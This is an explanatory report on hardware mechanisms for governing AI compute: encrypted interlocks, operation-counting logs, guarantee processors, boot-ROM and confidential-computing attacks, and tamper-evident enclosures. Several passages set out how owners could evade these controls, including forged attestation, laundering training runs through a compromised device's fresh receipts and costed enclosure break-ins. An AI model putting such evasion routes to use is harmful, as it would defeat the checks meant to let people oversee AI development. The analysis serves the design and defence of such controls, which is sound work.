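| Traffic that the device encrypts | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
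|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the link to the server and the wider network | 1.28 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink, the fast link to nearby GPUs | 9 × 10^11 | 6.8 × 10^13 | 3% |
| Accelerator memory | 3 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 11% |

(Petrie and Aarne's printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory figure, but their result of 0.5 per cent fits the PCIe speed.) These are order-of-magnitude estimates for a device without dedicated encryption circuits. Such circuits are more efficient, and modern network cards already contain ones that run at up to 100 gigabytes a second. An interlock on NVLink would need nine times that speed, and one on the memory path 30 times.

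Protecting memory takes more than encryption. To detect changes to stored data, a device must also store and read check values, and *SeDA* (2025) identifies these extra memory accesses as a major overhead in secure accelerators. Interlocks on the memory path exist for other processors. For example, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Helios Secure Processor IP* offers a block that sits between a processor and its memory controller and encrypts and authenticates every read and write. It is unclear whether such a block could handle three terabytes a second.

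If the interlock is too slow for all the traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could authenticate only a pseudo-random sample. That would save work but leave most of the traffic readable.

Encryption also introduces new ways to fail. In AES-GCM, a device that uses the same nonce twice may reveal its key, so the circuit that supplies nonces must never repeat one. And because all recipients of a chip's data share one session key, an attacker who broke into one recipient could forge messages from the sender. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device occasionally use its own private key to sign a hash of what it has sent.

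### Counting operations across a cluster

With authenticated links in place, the interlocks can count the operations behind a model. The log of separate entries that prevents double counting, described earlier, works like this:

1. Each accelerator switches off long enough to lose any stored data, then starts with a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Its interlock puts the whole log in front of any data it sends to another accelerator.
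3. The receiving interlock adds any sources it didn't have. Where both logs contain the same source, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A has done 4 units of work when it sends data to chip C, and C does 1 unit itself. C's log now has 4 units for A and 1 for C. Chip B then sends data to C. B did 2 units of its own after receiving an earlier result from A, sent when A had done 3 units, so B's log has 3 units for A and 2 for B. C keeps the 4 for A and adds B's 2 to its own 1, for a total of 7.

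An entry takes about 28 bytes: 16 for the session number, 12 for the count, and one bit to show whether the source is an accelerator or unknown outside data. A million sources therefore need roughly 30 megabytes, and the 10,000 chips in the earlier example need only 0.28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, which holds if the messages are large. A chip that sent 1,000 small messages a second, each with a 30-megabyte log in front, would use 30 gigabytes a second on logs, nearly a third of a fast network card's capacity. Some devices would have to summarise the counts of whole groups, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for certain networks.

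Hardware failures could also lengthen the log. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If every interruption gave all the chips new session numbers, the final log would have about 7.5 million entries and take up about 210 megabytes.

The interlock must also account for work the accelerator does while a message is on its way out. It can add a fixed reserve to the count in advance and stop the message if the accelerator uses up the reserve. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the receivers keep the highest count for each source instead of adding the counts together.

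Outside data is harder to handle. If the waiting period described earlier were three months, an owner who tried to reach 10^27 operations through ten runs of 10^26, passing each result to the next run as ordinary data, would spend more than two years on the nine waits. A delay of seconds might be enough to stop an owner from splitting a run among groups of chips that work in parallel, but the interlock would have to store the data during the delay. Three seconds of data at the full speed of a fast network card is 300 gigabytes, several times the memory of an H100. Most outside data arrives more slowly, but a designer would have to decide what the device does when data arrives at full speed.

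All of this assumes that the interlock has a measure of how much work its accelerator has done. That measure could come from the accelerator's counters, the programs it runs, or its power use. If it comes from the counters, the trusted part must include the accelerator.

### Checking what the accelerator did

Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious proposal for rules about the kind of work chips do is a complete record of the computation. Developers would declare each step, such as "multiply these two blocks of numbers", and the guarantee processor would check the declarations and link them into a graph. It could then use the graph to determine whether the chips were training a model, or whether a safety test had run properly.

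Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would record ten steps a second at a kilobyte each, or 10 kilobytes a second. Over a 116-day run, that comes to about 100 gigabytes per chip, which a device could store. The 10,000 chips together would produce a petabyte, more than any single guarantee processor could hold or check. The processors would have to analyse the graph jointly, and the program that coordinates them would have to be trusted too.

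The guarantee processor also needs evidence that the declarations are true. Petrie and Aarne want it to recompute a random part of each result, so they say it should be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the units that do the calculations) on a Blackwell chip. If it checks a random 192nd of each result and the owner falsifies one small patch, it has about a 1 in 192 chance of finding that patch. After 1,000 falsified results, the chance that it has missed them all is about 0.5 per cent. At ten steps a second, an owner who falsified every result would probably be caught within two minutes. The owner must not be able to predict which part the processor will check, or feed it false copies of the data.

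This speed is hard to reach with a small, simple processor. Even on the slower H100, a 192nd of the chip's capacity is about 10^13 operations a second. A microcontroller like the one in Earl Grey does around 10^8, so it is about 100,000 times too slow. The guarantee processor would need a small security chip for the keys, signatures and updates, and a much faster unit for the recalculations. A flaw in the fast unit could hide a violation, though it would not by itself expose the keys. Petrie and Aarne say a slower processor might still be workable, but would take longer to catch a cheat.

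Simpler alternatives require less of the processor but depend more on other people or software. Chips could store only hashes of occasional memory snapshots, and human auditors could examine the full data later, but developers would then have to show the auditors confidential details. A program could guess the type of workload from power use and traffic, but owners could modify their workloads until the program misclassified them. Chips could also restrict developers to using the accelerator through an approved software framework, but that framework would have to be free of loopholes.

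### Where to put the guarantee processor

How much the guarantee processor can monitor depends on its location, and the locations where it can monitor the most are often the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

| Location | Data it sees | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | Instructions, memory and internal state | Hard, because the surrounding chip is proprietary, though the block itself could be open |
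| Separate chiplet beside the die | Whatever passes through it | Easier, because outsiders can inspect it apart from the accelerator |
| In the accelerator's memory | Model weights and other working data | Simpler than the accelerator and similar across types |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and memory through direct reads | Fairly simple, and another company can build it |
| Server control module | Power use, and perhaps memory through direct reads | Easy to replace with an open version |

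Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors. One of them can access everything in the GPU, so new firmware could in theory turn it into a guarantee processor. Rival states would then have to trust Nvidia's proprietary design. Memory chips would be an attractive alternative, since every leading accelerator needs them and few companies can make them, but they have little or no programmable computing ability yet.

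Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for developers outside the chip companies. It already sits on the path between servers and can encrypt data, and Amazon swaps in its own cards on Nvidia's rack systems. But the card misses traffic that never leaves the rack. In Nvidia's NVL72, 72 Blackwell chips exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. The card would have to read that data from the accelerators' memory, and a sophisticated owner might falsify those reads because they pass through several other components. Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks such reads. The gap may be tolerable for a limit on very large runs, because 72 chips at the 10^15 operations a second of the earlier examples would need 44 years to reach 10^26 operations. Any faster run would have to send data through the cards.

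The server control module is a plug-in board that manages the server. Replacing it hardly disturbs the accelerators, but it is off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the single guarantee processor with Petrie's thousands of blocks and with the counters already on the chip. It finds that one enclosed processor is easier to protect physically than blocks spread over the whole surface, but notes that everything then depends on that processor. It recommends the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and enclosed processors where more assurance is needed. It leaves open how much performance is lost when all traffic passes through the processor. The percentages above answer only part of that question, because they measure computing work and not the delay added to each message.

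### How outsiders can look for backdoors

A dedicated guarantee processor is easier to audit than an accelerator because it is smaller, it can be slower, and its designers can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors could then pick finished chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with the published design. *SYNFI* (2022), which describes a tool for testing a security chip's design against fault attacks before manufacture, points out that an open design frees buyers from having to trust the maker but also lets attackers search it for weaknesses. The protections therefore have to work even against attackers who know how they work.

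Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some or all of the checking program on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users configure after manufacture. A dishonest factory could still hide a circuit in the FPGA, but it would not know what each part of the chip would later do. The FPGA's regular structure also makes irregularities easier to spot in a scan. Users can also load different configurations that do the same job, so that a hidden circuit designed for one configuration fails on another. But the device has to protect the configuration as carefully as its firmware, because anyone who can change the configuration can change the processor.

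A third method is to run the same instructions on guarantee processors from three manufacturers and act on the answer that at least two of them produce. If one maker has planted a backdoor, the other two processors outvote that maker's. A single compromised processor also cannot stop the chip by disagreeing, as it could with the pair from rival blocs described earlier. As an invented example, if each maker had an independent 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two were would be 2.8 per cent, and those two would still have to coordinate their attack.

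Voting does not protect against a mistake that all three share, such as a bug in an open design that they all build. Three separate designs would avoid this, but auditors would have three times as much to read. The circuit that counts the votes is also a single point of failure, though it is simple enough for outsiders to examine thoroughly.

### Prototypes so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a working guarantee processor for a data-centre accelerator. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but they show only roughly what a chip is doing. *WADJET* (2026) proposes and reports experiments with an architecture for authorising whole jobs on accelerators built with FPGAs. Its chips combine an ordinary processor with configurable logic, so the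 results are weak evidence of whether an interlock could keep up with a data-centre GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip counting among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites other researchers who found no functional prototypes.

Petrie and Aarne's estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of remaining work, not counting the work of combining the parts. They allow 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network cards, 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor, and 2 to 10 for a simple enclosure. Recording the computation and translating accelerator programs into that record would take about 24, and writing the programs that check the record would take at least 14. At least 38 of the person-years would therefore go into software that the signers could later replace.

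## Flaws in the fixed part and physical attack

A mistake in read-only boot code stays in every chip the manufacturer has already sold. Several companies have dealt with such mistakes, and their experience suggests what the signers of a flexHEG could do. Even faultless boot code would not stop an owner with tools and time from physically attacking the hardware.

### The flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1

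In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published an attack on the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra chips, including the Tegra X1 that runs Nintendo's Switch console. Temkin blamed a "coding mistake", according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). In the USB recovery mode, the code did not limit the length of the data it copied. Anyone holding the console could run their own software before the chip switched on its protections, and read the secrets in its fuses. Nintendo had shipped around 15 million consoles by then, all of them vulnerable, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*.

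Temkin said that the factory could make small corrections to this boot ROM but nobody could change it afterwards. Nintendo could therefore fix only consoles it had not yet made. According to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018), a well-known Switch hacker reported in July 2018 that some new consoles no longer had the flaw, and a redesigned model was on its way. The factory had apparently burned the correction into the fuses of the new chips. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of older consoles at nearly 20 million.

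Other companies used the same family of chips. Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode on its products, so the flawed code was still there but attackers could no longer reach it. Toradex, which makes small computer modules, planned no action because the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot, according to its *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018).

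Cisco's remedy worked because its products did not need the recovery mode and its customers wanted protection from strangers who might attack over USB. Many Switch owners wanted to keep the flaw, and the hacker who noticed the new consoles advised owners not to install updates. An owner who wanted to escape a flexHEG's rules would also avoid updates.

### Two flaws from 2026

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an attack on the boot code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) reports that millions of devices are affected. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), they will remain vulnerable permanently, like the models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X after a similar discovery in 2019. Apple introduced the A12 in 2018, so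 nearly eight years passed before the flaw became public. A long period without a known flaw is therefore weak evidence that boot code has none.

The other case concerns Caliptra, one of the two designs that Petrie and colleagues suggest as a basis for the guarantee processor. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835* (August 2026), an attacker can get past secure boot in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's read-only code. The chip then runs altered firmware, but its attestation still contains the hash of the approved file. An inspector would see a valid statement that the chip was running version 13 when it was running something else. The attacker must first take over the firmware of another controller on the same chip, and the Caliptra project rates the severity as medium, 5.6 out of 10. Caliptra's open design did not prevent the mistake, though it may have helped people find it.

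A formal proof of the boot code would probably take a few person-years. It should have caught the missing length check in the Tegra. It might have missed the Apple flaw, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, combines a setting in the boot code with a hardware defect in the USB controller. To catch the Caliptra flaw, the proof would have had to cover what other parts of the chip could do to the firmware after it was checked and before it started running.

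### The same event in an enforcement core

Suppose a million chips enforce the limit of 10^26 operations, and somebody finds a way to bypass their start-up check with only a cable and a restart. The signers release firmware version 14, but a dishonest owner can instead start firmware that reports the same version number and doesn't count operations.

Refusing to renew licences would not stop an owner who has used a flaw in the boot code to replace the firmware, because the firmware normally checks the licence. It would stop only the chips whose owners had not used the flaw. Petrie's chip-licence blocks would do better because they check licences in circuits that run no firmware, so a flaw in the boot code would not let an owner bypass the check.

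The signers could also recall the chips. If each chip cost $30,000, a figure assumed for illustration, replacing a million of them would cost $30 billion, and owners who wanted to cheat would keep theirs. But if the signers offered a replacement for every old chip and let the old licences lapse, most honest owners would accept, and inspectors could concentrate on the chips that nobody returned. A recall would be much cheaper if the guarantee processor were a network card, because the signers could replace the card and leave the accelerator in place. This is an advantage of the retrofitted design, although its guarantee processor is easier to separate from the accelerator.

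Until the replacements arrive, inspectors cannot rely on the chips' own reports and need outside evidence, such as power readings, recordings of network traffic, seals and cameras. Owners of secret data centres would not provide any of this.

Aarne and Petrie proposed using two guarantee processors from rival blocs to defend against backdoors. This would also help against accidental flaws. If the two makers wrote their boot code separately, an owner would need a flaw in each to bypass enforcement. A flaw in one design could still lock the chips.

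The damage depends on when the flaw becomes public. If it surfaced after eight years, as Apple's did, most of the affected chips would no longer matter for frontier development, judging by Epoch AI's estimate. But the Switch had been on sale for little more than a year when Temkin published her attack.

### Attacks on confidential computing

The first flexHEG systems would rely on the confidential-computing features of ordinary server processors, chiefly Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both are meant to isolate a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a server) from the server's operator. Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs depends on them because it uses such a virtual machine as its anchor of trust.

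Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since 2025. The table shows four attacks, as described by KU Leuven (Battering RAM), SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* (TEE.fail), Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

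| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Outcome | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Reads sensitive data on Intel and AMD servers | Security advisories; physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Steals attestation keys; defeats Nvidia's GPU attestation | Security advisories; physical attacks are out of scope |
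| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's start-up firmware | None | Reads and changes protected memory on AMD servers; forges attestation | AMD released firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation on Intel; more limited on AMD | Physical attacks are out of scope; no simple patch |

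TEE.fail matters most for AI because it lets an owner run work on a GPU without protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. A system that based its receipts on that attestation would accept false ones.

Intel and AMD never promised that their secure enclaves would withstand physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the bank mainly fears intruders and dishonest staff. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that the technology is meant to separate the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. Under a treaty, the party that runs the chip is the suspect, and it can open its own servers at any time.

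The prices cover equipment only, and the research behind the attacks took experts months or years. But later attackers need less skill because the researchers published the schematics for TEE.fail and the design and code for DDRop. The KU Leuven researchers say that Battering RAM leaves no physical traces, so an inspection may not reveal an attack. Earlier devices for attacking newer memory were bulky and slowed the server's memory, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

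Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that software protected this way would probably not withstand sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They thought it might be enough for domestic regulation, because a company could hardly hide a major effort to defeat it. Later attacks weaken this argument, because buying a $200 board is not a major effort. A company would still risk prosecution and exposure by whistleblowers, so their conclusion may hold for companies with a lot to lose.

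An attacker who can break one server with software can break thousands with almost no extra effort, but the vendor can often send out a repair. AMD's updates against Fabricked cover three generations of its server processors. The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025 and published it when the embargo ended in April 2026, so customers did not know about it during those eight months. Later in 2026, Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one of them as a software-only attack on the same internal routing system that Fabricked exploited. It also lets an attacker forge attestation reports.

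Attestation can also mislead even when every chip works as designed. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that lets a user check a remote machine's attestation while connecting to it. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and an attacker could still divert the user to a compromised machine in all seven cases, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include WhatsApp's private AI service, one of those on which Gloria Z proposed to build verification. The check shows which software a genuine machine runs but not where the machine is, so an inspector who receives a valid attestation from a declared data centre may be connected to a computer somewhere else.

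### An attack on fuses

Most of these attacks target the server around the accelerator, but in November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate attacked an Nvidia chip directly. She disturbed the power supply of a CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card with the same die as the data-centre A100, and wrote to fuses that Nvidia had locked. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, this raised the card's usable memory from 8 gigabytes to as much as 80 and restored processing units that Nvidia had switched off.

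Nvidia says it had added countermeasures against fault injection by the Ampere generation, to which this die belongs, but they evidently did not stop this attack. A common countermeasure, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is to repeat an important step several times and compare the results.

The case matters because fixed cores rely heavily on fuses, for instance to record revoked keys and whether to destroy a chip or only erase its secrets. An owner who can write locked fuses could change such settings. But the evidence comes from one researcher's work on a 2021 card, and it does not show that later chips have the same weakness or that anyone can restore a blown fuse. She used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to design the circuit board for the attack, which suggests that the skill needed is becoming easier to obtain.

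### What an enclosure adds

An enclosure around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor would cover much of the wiring exposed in today's servers. The memory attacks in the table all require access to the connection between a processor and its memory, so they are a reason both to use enclosures and to be cautious about early systems without them.

The simplest enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to be quicker to build. They suggest adapting methods used to monitor nuclear material, such as seals and continuous video. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

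Inspectors can check a random sample of seals rather than every one. If an owner had opened 100 of 10,000 enclosures, and the seals showed it, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those opened. If the owner had opened only five, the chance would be about 14 per cent.

A better enclosure destroys secrets when somebody opens it. One version derives the device's key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the wall changes the mesh, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key it needs to sign statements and decrypt its data. This works without a battery. However, reconstructing the key might take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne think some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

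Losing the key also does not necessarily disable the accelerator. The manufacturer could encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, with the key from the casing. But an attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every opened chip, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could supply that copy.

Enclosures that respond actively have sensors that run all the time, powered by a battery when the device is unplugged. The sensors can measure the mesh directly or monitor how radio waves behave inside the casing. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype of the radio method, which had been tested only with metallic probes when they wrote. They also suggest spreading sensors through the enclosure so that each can trigger the response independently. Every accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well, and inspectors would investigate any that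 stopped sending it. This would help only where the owner allows outgoing messages, and Dalrymple did not want to require owners to allow them.

### Certified devices, heat and repairs

Manufacturers have used such casings for decades to protect small processors that store cryptographic keys. FIPS 140, a US government standard, ranks these devices from level 1 to level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. Neither company publishes much about its protections, since hardware security often depends on keeping the design secret, and this secrecy would make it harder for rival countries to check the protections under a treaty.

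These devices also produce far less heat than an accelerator. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to leave the casing. Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for the barrier:

- Between the chip and its cooling plate, the barrier has to be very thin and conduct heat well.
- Outside the cooling plate, it can be thicker, but air or liquid has to pass through it. Metal foam could let air in while blocking any straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the casing and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

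Repairs are also difficult, because nobody should open an enclosure once the manufacturer has closed it. A casing around a whole rack would be easier to design and would fit existing standards, but nobody could replace a single failed chip inside it. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory.

The number of spares depends on how often chips fail. Suppose an owner wants 72 working accelerators in a sealed rack after five years. If 1 per cent fail each year, the rack needs about 76 at the start, or 5 per cent more. If 5 per cent fail each year, it needs about 93, or 29 per cent more. That would exceed 20 per cent, the added cost that Petrie and Aarne call significant even for a project with high-level backing. Spares are also harder to use in some networks. In Nvidia's NVL72, all chips connect through central switches, so a spare can easily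 take over. Google's TPU accelerators connect in a grid, where a dead chip disrupts its neighbours' routes.

A large casing also makes an attack more rewarding, because an attacker who opens one gets many accelerators. If the casings were small, perhaps each around a single chip, the attacker would have to break into each one separately.

### The cost of each opened chip

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This cost matters because a limit on large training runs only has to stop an owner from freeing thousands of chips. Opening a few in a laboratory would not help much with a run of 10^26 operations.

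An attack has a one-time research cost and a cost for each chip. A research cost of $100 million is $10,000 per chip when spread over 10,000 chips, but only $100 per chip over a million. A large state could therefore ignore the research cost and consider only the work on each chip and the value of the chips that the tamper response destroys when an attempt fails.

The next table shows the cost of freeing 10,000 chips, again at $30,000 per chip and excluding research. The figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

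| Cost of each attempt | Attempts that succeed | Chips destroyed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 99% | About 100 | $5 million |
| $10,000 | 90% | About 1,100 | $144 million |
| $10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | $500 million |
| $100,000 | 90% | About 1,100 | $1.1 billion |

Ten thousand unrestricted chips would cost $300 million at the same price. In the lower two rows, an owner would do better to buy unrestricted chips if they could. A state under an export ban may not have that choice and might pay more, so an enclosure has to be stronger to stop such a state than to stop a company.

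Time also limits evasion. If a skilled team needed two days per chip, 50 teams would need 400 days to free 10,000 chips, and the owner would have to hide them all from inspectors for that long. An imperfect tamper response is still useful, because even if only half of the attempts fail, the owner loses as many chips as it frees.

A flaw in the boot code can remove all of this protection. Once someone publishes an attack that needs only a cable, unlocking another chip takes a few minutes, and the enclosure detects no intrusion if the cable uses an ordinary port. An enclosure that left no such port accessible would have prevented the Tegra attack, so designers could reduce this risk by disabling every recovery mode before they seal the device.

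Some violations need only one opened chip. An owner who extracted the private key of a single guarantee processor could sign false receipts. With the counting method described earlier, the owner could train a model up to the limit, pass its weights through the compromised device, and give them a fresh receipt that shows almost no operations. Ten thousand intact chips would then accept the weights as new and continue the training. To prevent this, the chips could require receipts from several devices for any large set of weights, which would force the owner to open many of them. The signers could also cancel a stolen key if they found out about the theft. Stealing a model's weights also takes only one opened chip, so even a cost of several million dollars per device might not deter either violation.
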